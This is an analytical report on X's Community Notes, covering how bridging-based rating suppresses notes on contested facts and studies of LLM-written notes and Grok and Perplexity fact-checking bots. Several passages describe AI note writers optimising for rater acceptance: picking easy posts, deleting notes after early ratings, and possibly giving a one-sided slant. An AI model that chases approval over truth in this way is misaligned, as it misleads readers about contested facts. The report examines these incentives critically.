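They also tested whether the axis X infers matches real politics in 13 countries. They estimated each X account's political position from the members of parliament it followed, then checked whether that position predicted which side of X's axis the notes under the account's posts fell on. Given two notes from opposite sides, the accounts' positions would identify which was which about 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. So Community Notes seems to identify each country's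 main political divide and require agreement across it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content "by design". They are right that a rule requiring opposing camps to agree will publish less where the camps disagree. But "under-moderates" implies that many of the unpublished notes deserved publication, and their study did not measure those notes' accuracy. Election notes may also be worse on average, since some people write them to score political points. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell on their author's own side of the left/right axis, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A low publication rate can result from one side blocking good notes as well as from raters correctly rejecting partisan ones, and ISD's 25 election notes suggest that both happen often.

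X does publish some political corrections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among American notes citing a professional fact-checker, X published 26.9% of those by right-leaning writers and 17.6% of those by left-leaning writers. This may be because right-leaning writers tend to correct left-leaning posts, so their notes combine a source that left-leaning contributors use more with a correction that right-leaning raters welcome. If so, an assistant might win more acceptance by looking for sources that are inconvenient to their own side, although Essayli's statement was such a source and wasn't enough in Los Angeles.

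### A second axis of disagreement

Divides other than left against right also keep notes from the public. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether X's single axis is enough by giving each rater and note additional coordinates. They fitted the model to 98% of the ratings and used it to predict the remaining 2%. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on X's rating scale of 0 to 1.

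| Ratings to predict | No axis | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back 2% of all ratings | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |
| COVID and vaccine notes | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | not tested |
| Ukraine and Russia notes | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | not tested |

A second axis reduced the error in predicting the held-back ratings by another 6%, while a third hardly helped. Prediction is the right test because a model will always use an extra axis to fit the ratings it was trained on, whether or not that axis reflects a real pattern. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the two axes still shared the variation between notes about equally, but the predictions did not improve at all.

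The second axis could still have simply measured a note's subject or how controversial the note was. To rule this out, Andreou and Sirivianos left out all notes about COVID and Ukraine and learned the raters' positions from the other eight topics. They then kept those positions fixed, placed the COVID and Ukraine notes using half of their ratings, and predicted the other half. On both topics, adding the second axis improved the predictions more than the first axis had (last two rows of the table). How people rate notes on topics such as guns and climate therefore helps to predict how they will rate a vaccine note, beyond what the first axis can explain.

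Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions. Notes about Ukraine and COVID lie furthest out on it, and those about immigration and cryptocurrency lie near the middle. Their interpretation is plausible, because disputes about vaccines often set official bodies and mainstream media against people who distrust them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti offer some outside support, since they found that X's single axis partly tracks criticism of elites, notably in Japan and Brazil.

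But nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions. Their positions on the axis also vary slightly with how generously they rate, how far they are from the political centre, and their region or language. The transfer test doesn't settle the matter, because the second axis it recovered correlates only weakly with the one the researchers labelled, and equally weakly with left/right. There is good evidence that raters disagree in another lasting way, but weaker evidence that this disagreement is about trust in institutions.

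X rarely publishes notes that divide raters along this second axis, whatever it is called. A note that cites a public health agency, for example, might please Democrats and Republicans who trust the agency and annoy those in both parties who don't. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth that divided raters least on left/right, then sorted these notes by their distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the nearest fifth and only 11.7% of the farthest. Because all these notes had at least 100 ratings, a shortage of ratings can't explain most of the gap.

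It would be tempting to conclude that X should publish such notes, since they already bridge left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos do not, for two reasons:

- **The notes may be worse.** Their note intercepts are low even in a model with two axes, which means that raters found them less helpful overall. A two-axis model that kept X's current rule would not publish them either.
- **It isn't obvious what a better rule would require.** If X demanded agreement across both axes, it would publish fewer notes than now. If agreement across either axis were enough, it would publish more, including notes that one side of the other divide rejects.

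The researchers measured distance in both directions, so the farthest fifth can include notes that appeal mainly to people who distrust institutions and notes that appeal mainly to people who trust them. On vaccines, some of these notes would presumably contradict each other. X could not tell which were true by counting approval, so somebody would have to check.

The second axis may also help explain the low rate for Gaza. Election and immigration notes vary almost entirely along the left/right axis, whereas Gaza notes vary about as much along the second axis as along the left/right one. That would fit the dispute over the health ministry's death toll, in which people argued about the source as well as the number. But the second axis can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine notes have a similar spread and X publishes them twice as often as Gaza notes.

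De la Fuente and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. People across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes, but that trust might fall if it took on more controversial subjects. About half of the published notes they studied concerned lighter topics such as culture and entertainment. Most notes on conspiracy theories dealt with fringe beliefs such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing, while false claims about stolen elections were less likely to get a note. The argument is reasonable but speculative, since nobody has shown what happens to trust when X publishes more notes on divisive subjects.

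### How long readers wait

Even accepted notes arrive late. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note in the year to March 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found almost the same delay, 15 hours and 17 minutes, for the first two months of 2025. The median time from a note's submission to its acceptance was only 4 hours and 47 minutes. Most of the delay therefore seems to come before the accepted note is submitted, although medians can't simply be subtracted from each other.

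The delay matters because people see most posts soon after they go up. Laprevotte cites studies that found notes typically became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement.

Political disagreement does not seem to slow down the notes that X ends up displaying. In the ISD data, the median delay was 13.2 hours for political posts and 16.8 hours for others. But these figures cover only posts that received a visible note, so they exclude the Los Angeles notes, which X never displayed.

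### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's alternative rule compares a new note with notes that X published earlier, and is meant to publish more notes sooner. It keeps X's estimates of the raters' viewpoints and generosity but drops the threshold on the note intercept.

For each camp, Laprevotte records the note's total support, its total opposition, the number of ratings, and the number from people far from the centre. Support and opposition depend on how far each rating is above or below that rater's usual level, with a cap on how much one person can contribute. This gives eight measures in all, four for each camp. X would publish a note if it met these conditions:

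- It is at least as strong on all eight measures as each of five notes that X published earlier.
- No note that X rated "not helpful" is at least as strong as it is on all eight.
- Its total support equals that of about eight typical ratings or more.
- It would still meet the other conditions if one more person in either camp opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

The earlier notes can be on any topic. For example, five notes about scams could serve as precedents for a note about Gaza if the Gaza note had at least as much support and no more opposition in each camp.

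In Laprevotte's replay of 857,256 notes, the rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had published and added 35,945 others. On the notes that both systems selected, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. The average gain was 9.3 hours, because the rule was much faster on notes that X took a long time to publish. The median gain is small compared with a delay of more than 15 hours, and no publication rule can shorten the wait for someone to write a note. Some of the additions were also premature, as about a third of those selected before their status locked no longer qualified on the ratings they had when it locked.

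The rule seems to help under-rated notes much more than deadlocked ones. Among the notes it added, a median of 6.4% of ratings were "not helpful", compared with 15.0% among the 22,596 notes that X published but the rule did not select. If X switched to the new rule entirely, it would lose some of the most disputed notes it now publishes. Laprevotte proposes using the rule alongside the existing system, which would keep them.

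The way the rule counts opposition explains much of this. X's current score depends on an average, so a note can be published despite many negative ratings if it has enough positive ones. Laprevotte's rule uses totals. If 40 people in one camp strongly oppose a note, it can qualify only if X published five earlier notes despite at least as much opposition in that camp, however many other people support it. The rule compares only the totals at the time X decided to publish each note, and few notes are likely to have faced that much opposition by then.

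A rule that publishes more readily can also make it easier for people to manufacture false agreement by coordinating their ratings.

Laprevotte does not report how many of the added notes concerned elections, Gaza or vaccines. The Los Angeles rumour fell within the replay period, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 51 notes debunking it would have been shown under the rule. If NoteTracker was right that their raters were deadlocked, most of the notes would probably have stayed hidden.

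## Notes written by AI on X

Since September 2025, X has let automated accounts called AI note writers submit LLM-written Community Notes for people to rate. These accounts could supply more notes and do so sooner, but a shortage of notes was not the problem with the rumour about Spencer Pratt. On contested facts, AI writers would help most if people who usually disagree accepted their notes more readily than human-written ones.

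### How X admits and rewards AI writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the arrangement that X uses, in which people and LLMs both write notes but only people rate them. X labels AI notes on the rating form and scores them the same way as other notes.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe a test that a new AI writer has to pass on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% have to get past a filter for harassment and abuse. A small model called ClaimOpinion also estimates whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. This part is lenient, since only 30% of the notes have to score better than the lowest fifth of published notes.

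After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{not helpful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{not helpful} + \text{needs more ratings}}$$

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. The calculation excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. X also supplies feeds of posts, based on how many users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned the post.

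These rules give anyone who runs an AI writer a reason to look for sources and wording that both camps will accept, and a reason to avoid subjects on which one camp will reject any note.

### Li and Bakker's experiment

The most detailed evidence on how raters respond comes from Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It handled each post in four steps:

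1. A Grok model searches the web and X for evidence. Its instructions ask for sources from across the political spectrum. They also ask for background on the post's author and on how people reacted, to reduce the risk of treating a joke as a factual claim.
2. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judges whether the post needs a note. It turned down 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.
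3. GPT-5-mini drafts the note from the post and the search results.
4. Automatic checks test the links, the length and the ClaimOpinion score.

The software never looked at existing notes on a post, so it couldn't copy them. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 814 of the posts had notes from both. In all, 42,521 people gave the notes 108,169 ratings. Human contributors chose which posts to write about and when, so this was not a randomised experiment.

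Li and Bakker sorted the raters by viewpoint factor, which is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for people who rate like the right. They counted anyone between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral.

| Average share of "helpful" ratings | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 79.6% | 89.6% | 73.1% |
| Human notes | 68.1% | 76.8% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better than human notes in every group. If left and right are the two groups, the max-min agreement is about 73% for AI notes and 67% for human notes. AI notes were therefore more accepted across groups, at least on average, but their advantage over human notes was only about half as large on the right as in the other two groups.

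A statistical model of the individual ratings shows the pattern more finely. It scores a rating as 1, 0.5 or 0, as X does, and allows for the fact that some raters are more generous and some notes better than others. For a rater with viewpoint factor $f$, it estimates the advantage of an AI note as

$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

At the centre, $f$ is zero and the advantage is 0.104, or about 10 percentage points. The squared term reduces the advantage as raters get further from the centre in either direction. The middle term increases it on the left and reduces it on the right, so the advantage falls faster on the right.

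| Rater's viewpoint factor | Predicted rating, human note | Predicted rating, AI note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (far left) | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.749 | 0.849 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.104 |
| +0.5 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.013 |
| +1.0 (far right) | 0.595 | 0.422 | −0.173 |

The advantage peaks slightly left of centre, at about −0.23, and reaches zero near −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right. The model predicts that raters further right than that will prefer the human notes. The exact values at the ends of the table are unreliable because they depend on the curve having this simple shape, but the asymmetry also appears in other versions of the model. Two of them put the crossing point on the right even closer to the centre, at about +0.38 and +0.42. A version that uses three groups instead of a curve gives an advantage of 9.8 points among neutral raters,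 9.5 on the left and only 1.2 on the right.

Li and Bakker report that the AI notes were rated more positively "across the political spectrum". The group averages support this, but most of the improvement came from people in the middle and on the moderate left. The AI writer had little or no advantage with committed partisans, who tend to be the people whose acceptance is most in doubt on a contested fact.

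### Why X published fewer of the AI notes

X published a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%), even though the AI notes were rated better. Timing seems to be the main reason. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, whereas human contributors could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and X's scoring holds back notes with few ratings.

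The gap in publication rates between AI and human notes closes when the notes have had similar exposure. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. AI and human notes that arrived within half an hour of each other on the same post were also published at similar rates (21.6% and 20.7%), though only 102 AI notes had such a match.

Exposure therefore explains why the AI notes fell behind, but not why they failed to pull ahead once they had enough ratings, even though raters liked them much better on average. One possible reason, suggested by the viewpoint results, is that extra approval from the centre and the left counts for less in a bridging system if the right doesn't share it.

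To avoid the timing problem, Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes had an average note intercept of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Because notes on the same post now had the same raters, a larger or friendlier audience could not explain the difference. Both averages are far below the 0.40 needed for publication, mainly because each note had only about eight ratings left.

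The comparison can't correct for the order in which people read the notes. Someone who has already learned the facts from a human note may find a second note less useful or more convincing.

Other comparisons within the same post also show a modest advantage or none:

- When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings were the same 71.0% of the time. The AI note won 15.8% of the comparisons and the human note 13.2%.
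- Using X's own scores, the AI note beat the human note in 52.3% of pairs. If every post counts equally, however many notes it has, the figure drops to 46.4%.

The 10-point advantage probably partly reflects which posts and raters are in the sample. It falls to about 7 points when the model accounts for differences between posts.

### Sources and tone

The AI writer and the human contributors relied on noticeably different evidence.

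| Share of notes citing | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| X posts | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| CNN | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The search instructions called for sources across the political spectrum, but the ten sites the AI writer cited most included CNN, which most Republicans distrust, and no conservative outlet. This mix of sources may partly explain why the AI notes gained less on the right, although Li and Bakker did not test whether left and right responded differently to particular sources.

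They did compare the quality of the sources, using the website Media Bias/Fact Check. On its scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the sites in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. People could reasonably dispute these scores. The website's reviewers judge whole outlets, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a particular article is right, and a reader who thinks the reviewers favour mainstream media has no reason to defer to them. The AI notes also scored higher on a second measure that combines six sets of expert ratings, but Media Bias/Fact Check is one of the six, and a sceptic could object to the other five in the same way. The scores covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. Many of the missing links led to social media.

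This last gap matters because a link to a post can be the best evidence available, for example when it shows where a video first appeared. Human notes that cited X posts got somewhat better ratings than those that didn't, in line with what Solovev and Pröllochs found. Human notes with more links also got better ratings. Neither pattern held for AI notes.

Raters can tick reasons for their verdicts. Li and Bakker compared these for AI and human notes on the same posts:

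| Reason ticked | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *With a favourable or mixed rating* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *With an unfavourable or mixed rating* | | |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and a more neutral tone. The small difference in accuracy ratings, shown in the last row, could easily be chance. The AI writer seems to have framed and supported the facts better, which is useful but isn't evidence that it got more of them right.

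The AI writer's main weakness was writing unnecessary notes, often because it took a joke or an opinion literally. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives similar examples from other AI writers. One note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

### Why other studies report different figures

Li and Bakker tested one AI writer and point to Yilin Gong and Siqi Wu's *Characterizing AI fact-checkers and their contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a description of all of them. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), the full report of the R Street study, also covers the whole group. Purnell examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. R Street is a think tank, and Purnell uses the findings to argue against stricter regulation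 of platforms and AI.

In this sample X published a larger share of AI notes than of human notes, the opposite of what Li and Bakker found.

| Notes counted | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| One AI writer, and human notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| The same, with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| All AI writers, and human notes on any post (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
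| The same, counting only notes rated "helpful" or "not helpful" overall | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The human column largely resolves the conflict. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample were twice as likely to be public as human notes in general. Users had already flagged those posts, and the AI writer had already screened out many that didn't need a note. AI writers thus seem to work on posts where any note has a better chance. The ratings in Purnell's data point the same way, because 66.0% of ratings for AI notes were "helpful" compared with 62.8% for human notes, a small difference for a publication rate twice as high. (The AI writers in the two studies also differ, so Li and Bakker's 13% and Purnell's 18% don't conflict.)

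Purnell found that AI notes also did better than human ones on divisive subjects. X published 15.8% of AI notes about politics and 5.7% of human ones, a wider gap than for notes in general. The gap was narrower for war and conflict, at 13.2% and 7.1%. R Street concludes that AI writers can extend corrections on contested topics. That may well be true, but "politics" includes both easy and hard cases, and AI writers have a strong incentive to pick the easy ones. Comparing AI and human notes on the same political posts would be much more informative.

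The last row of the table, which Purnell calls the "verdict success rate" and treats as a measure of quality, is the least useful for contested facts. It leaves out the failures that matter most here, which are notes that X held back because their support came mainly from one side.

Of the 22,499 AI notes still marked "Needs More Ratings", Purnell classes 7,040 as short of ratings and takes a status code in X's data to mean that a polarisation filter blocked the rest. If that reading is right, the filter stopped about 15,500 notes, roughly half of all those the AI writers submitted.

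This also makes one of the study's projections look too optimistic. Purnell estimates that if people rated the 7,040 neglected notes, X would publish 6,193 of them. That assumes they would be published as often as notes that received a verdict. Of all the AI notes that X published, rejected or blocked, about 26% were published, which is close to Li and Bakker's 27.9% for well-rated AI notes. At that rate, X would publish about 1,800 of the neglected notes.

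### How much of Community Notes is now AI-written

Estimates of the share of published notes written by AI range from 5% to more than half, mostly because the share grew quickly.

| Period | AI share of published notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September to early November 2025 | 5–10% a day | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | about 18% | Indicator |
| September 2025 to March 2026, combined | 13.9% | Purnell |
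| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | 52%, from one AI writer | Miller and colleagues |

The first figure is from *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), in the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported the winter figures. Purnell's 13.9% is an average over seven months in which AI output rose from 93 notes a month to about 8,000, so it was out of date when the study appeared in June. By then Indicator had found that eight AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes.

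AI's share of proposed notes is lower than its share of published notes. AI wrote 7.4% of the proposed notes in Purnell's sample, and the writer in the last row of the table wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June.

Miller and colleagues built that writer, the Community Writer. It uses two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot model, and runs several accounts, so some of Indicator's eight may belong to it. It follows the same rules as outside developers' writers, and its code is public. X published notes on roughly 8% to 10.5% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted one, depending on the main feed, so its large share comes more from volume than from an exceptional success rate.

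The Community Writer has also largely overcome the delay that held back Li and Bakker's notes. It draws on a larger feed in which the median post is about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest feed. When the Community Writer and another writer both wrote a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

Human contributors are still needed. Among posts with a published note in June, 30% had only human proposals and 42% had only AI ones. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X publishes each day grew by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined.

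### Training a writer on acceptance

The Community Writer uses past ratings at almost every stage. One model predicts which posts will get a published note, and the system skips many of the others. One of its two Grok models had extra training on what raters previously found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, software checks the early ratings every minute, sorted by the raters' viewpoint, and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

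All this saves volunteers a lot of time. The Community Writer's notes accounted for only 22% of all ratings. One check also directly concerns whether a note is true. If a note says a picture is old, the software looks for the same picture in the linked source.

On contested facts, though, the method could strengthen one side's veto. The model that selects posts learns from whether X published any note on them, so posts about Spencer Pratt's vote count would enter its training data as not worth correcting, although the rumour was false. If one side also rejected the first few notes on such a subject, the software might delete those notes before anyone else saw them. Miller and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but the design does not reward a true note that one side rejects.

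Purnell warns that a small number of operators could give the whole system a consistent bias. Large writers could do this through their choice of posts. Bridging offers some protection against one-sided notes, but much less against a writer that accurately corrects one party's false posts and ignores the other's. Each note might deserve publication, and both sides might accept it, but the notes as a whole could still favor one party.

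Counting sources won't settle whether this is happening, because the counts don't show which claims the notes corrected or whose posts they appeared under. Across all AI writers, Purnell found 930 links to the New York Times and 929 to Fox News, along with 1,020 to Al Jazeera and 526 to the Times of Israel.

### Errors in AI notes

Neither Li and Bakker nor Purnell had experts check the notes, whereas medical reviewers checked the vaccine notes in the JAMA study. The evidence on accuracy is mostly examples.

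CJR found "numerous" AI notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context. In October 2025 an AI writer named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on an MSNBC video of a protest against Donald Trump in Boston. The note wrongly stated that the video was from 2017. Another AI note said a September 2025 event happened after Trump's presidency had ended, and a third called him a private citizen.

X did not publish any of these three notes, so human rating seems to have worked. But an AI note can mislead people without winning cross-group acceptance. Contributors could see the Boston note as a draft, screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

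CJR does not give an error rate, and human contributors make mistakes too. Zesty's record was otherwise respectable. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that 174 of Zesty's 1,143 notes (15%) had been published by mid-November. The second most successful contributor, a person, had 105 of 443 published (24%). Li and Bakker's AI writer had a higher publication rate than about 85% of human contributors. AI writers thus do better than most human contributors, but don't yet match the best.

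AI notes also depend on other people's reporting. Snopes appears far more often in Li and Bakker's AI notes than in the human ones, and the AI writers in Purnell's sample often cited PolitiFact and other professional fact-checkers. If those organisations shrank, AI writers would lose some of their best evidence. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), fact-checkers welcomed the wider coverage that community systems provide but worried about uneven quality and bias.

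### Building on notes that people have written

An AI system can also start from notes that people have already proposed. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, found that on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note gets enough support from both sides to appear. They had an LLM combine the proposals into a single "supernote". According to Laprevotte, a separate model trained to predict how helpful people will find a note then scored the results.

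Recruited study participants rated supernotes as significantly more helpful than contributors' notes on the same posts. This is encouraging, but X's raters come to notes by choice and often care about the subject. A supernote also merges existing notes, so it can't help with posts that have none.

Merging could help most when several notes each contain part of the answer, or when a good source appears in a badly worded note. It is less likely to help when one side rejects the conclusion. Raters who rejected the notes debunking the Pratt rumour might also have rejected an excellent supernote that combined them. Choosing the text with the best predicted ratings also creates an incentive to omit details that one side dislikes, sometimes including the correction itself.

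X is testing Collaborative Notes, in which an LLM drafts a note and contributors rate the draft and suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), 893 Democrats and Republicans wrote notes on political posts. GPT-4 argued against each note, supported it or merely restated it, and the writers then revised their work. Another 1,354 people from both parties rated the original and revised notes.

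Writers used counterarguments less often than supportive feedback, but among writers who engaged with the feedback, counterarguments were the most likely to improve the note. Raters in both parties saw more improvement when writers had used more of the feedback, and the effect was slightly stronger among Democrats. Whether writers thought the feedback came from an AI or a human expert made no significant difference. However, Mohammadi and Yasseri measured engagement by how closely the revised note resembled the feedback, and people who engage with criticism may be better at revising anyway. Comparing everyone who received each kind of feedback would therefore give stronger evidence for the value of counterarguments than this result does.

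## Chatbots as fact-checkers for users of opposing parties

Unlike a Community Note, a chatbot's answer doesn't need anyone's approval to appear. Since March 2025, X users have been able to reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, the platform's own chatbot, usually within minutes. The AI search company Perplexity runs a bot on X that works the same way. Democrats and Republicans may not both accept the answers.

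### Who asks which bot

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that people made to the two bots between February and September 2025. The latest revision includes 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?*.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity. Two people who disagree about a post may therefore take it to different bots. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, which may explain the partisan split.

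Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers and ordinary crowds have produced the same pattern in other studies. That is some evidence that the posts really differ in accuracy, but counting verdicts by party can't rule out a slant shared by fact-checkers and chatbots, so it won't convince a Republican who thinks there is one.

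### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers and with each other

Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts for the revised study. Grok-3, the model tested, gave the same verdict as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers gave the same verdict as each other 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point gap is very weak evidence of a real difference.

Grok-3 therefore agreed with the professionals about as well as they agreed with each other. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the professionals agreed far less often than the medical reviewers of vaccine notes did. The posts that people ask Grok about may be much harder to classify, or the fact-checkers may have had to choose between finer categories. Either way, the result doesn't show that Grok-3 was right 58% of the time, because the right answer is unclear for many of these posts.

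An earlier version of the study, which used 100 posts, was less favourable to the bots. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X, so the model's setup also seems to matter.

The earlier version also reports that the bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, and on the remaining third they differed less sharply.

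*Fact-check?* reports apparently much higher agreement in requests from January and February 2026, but this check covered only clear verdicts by Grok and left out posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. In the earlier data, the bots agreed about 79% of the time (52.6 out of 66.2) if milder disagreements are also excluded. When both bots give a clear verdict, then, they seem to contradict each other on roughly one post in five. On those posts, a Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity would each get support from the bot they chose.

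Most of Grok's answers also give someone who distrusts it little to check. Only 30.4% of answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no support.

Breaking news is probably even harder for chatbots to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the bot's difficulties in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war images circulated on X.

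### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X. About 18% were requests to verify something, and 37% asked for other information. In the sample, 76.8% of users made only one request.

These exchanges concerned 69,157 posts, and contributors had written a Community Note on only 4.9% of them. Among the posts that people had asked Grok to verify, contributors had written a note on about 10%, but X displayed one on just 2.2%. Posts that drew more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a displayed note after the researchers controlled for other differences, which suggests that the two systems operate separately.

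Grok is much faster than the notes, with a median response time of under three minutes, whereas the median displayed note appeared 21 hours after the post. On 85.7% of the posts that eventually carried a note, somebody had asked Grok first. But few people see Grok's answers, which received a median of 44 views and zero likes. A displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post.

Unlike Community Notes, chatbots can also tell readers that a doubted post is true. X doesn't display notes that vouch for a post, however well people rate them. *Fact-check?* found that contributors had written 2,981 such notes on posts in its sample, and none was visible. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. These ratings are Grok's own, so the real share could differ, but people evidently ask about many true claims. When one side wrongly rejects a contested fact, a chatbot may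 be the only one of the two systems that can publicly confirm it.

Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of data to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after the bot's launch, contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months of data is little to base a trend on, and something else might have caused the shortfall. If Grok did cause it, some users left a system that checks whether different groups accept a note and turned to a faster one without that check.

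### An experiment with left-leaning and right-leaning bots

People on X choose which bot to ask, so observing them can't show whether a bot's politics affects how persuasive it is. He, Horne and Nevo therefore built two fact-checking bots and tested them on 705 Americans (*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 2026).

Both bots ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and could search the web. One could use only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express a left-leaning outlook. The other had the same setup with right-leaning outlets and a right-leaning outlook. Each bot had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", cite at least three sources from its permitted outlets, and stay under 300 words. Where possible, it also had to include one or two fact-checking sources such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check.

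In Study 1, 412 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. The participants then discussed four headlines with one bot and four with the other, asking as many questions as they liked, and rated each headline again. Nobody told them that the bots were partisan, but they saw a list of example outlets for each bot (including Mother Jones and the Guardian for one, Breitbart and Fox News for the other), and coloured badges marked each source as left or right. Most participants correctly perceived which way each bot leaned.

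In study 2, another 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts changed people's trust in headlines by nearly a full point on a five-point scale, and the bot's politics made little difference. In study 1, trust in true headlines rose only negligibly more when the bot was from the user's own side. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no effect of the bot's perceived political distance. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes an assistant can correct people across party lines.

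Wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines. When a bot wrongly rejected a true headline, trust fell about as much (−0.96) as it rose when a bot confirmed one (+0.93). Trust changed less when a bot endorsed a false headline, perhaps because many of those headlines already seemed dubious. The bots made few errors, so these averages rest on much less data than the ones for correct verdicts. Across the two studies, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, compared with 80–86% and 85–91% for the right-leaning bot.

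The design made it fairly easy for both bots to reach the same correct answer, because they had instructions to consult fact-checkers, and all the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from articles that fact-checkers had published. The experiment shows that presenting the same verdict in a left-leaning or right-leaning way makes little difference to its effect. It doesn't show that a bot with only left-leaning sources would reach the same verdict as one with only right-leaning sources, especially on a question such as the Gaza death toll, where no fact-checker can simply look up the answer.

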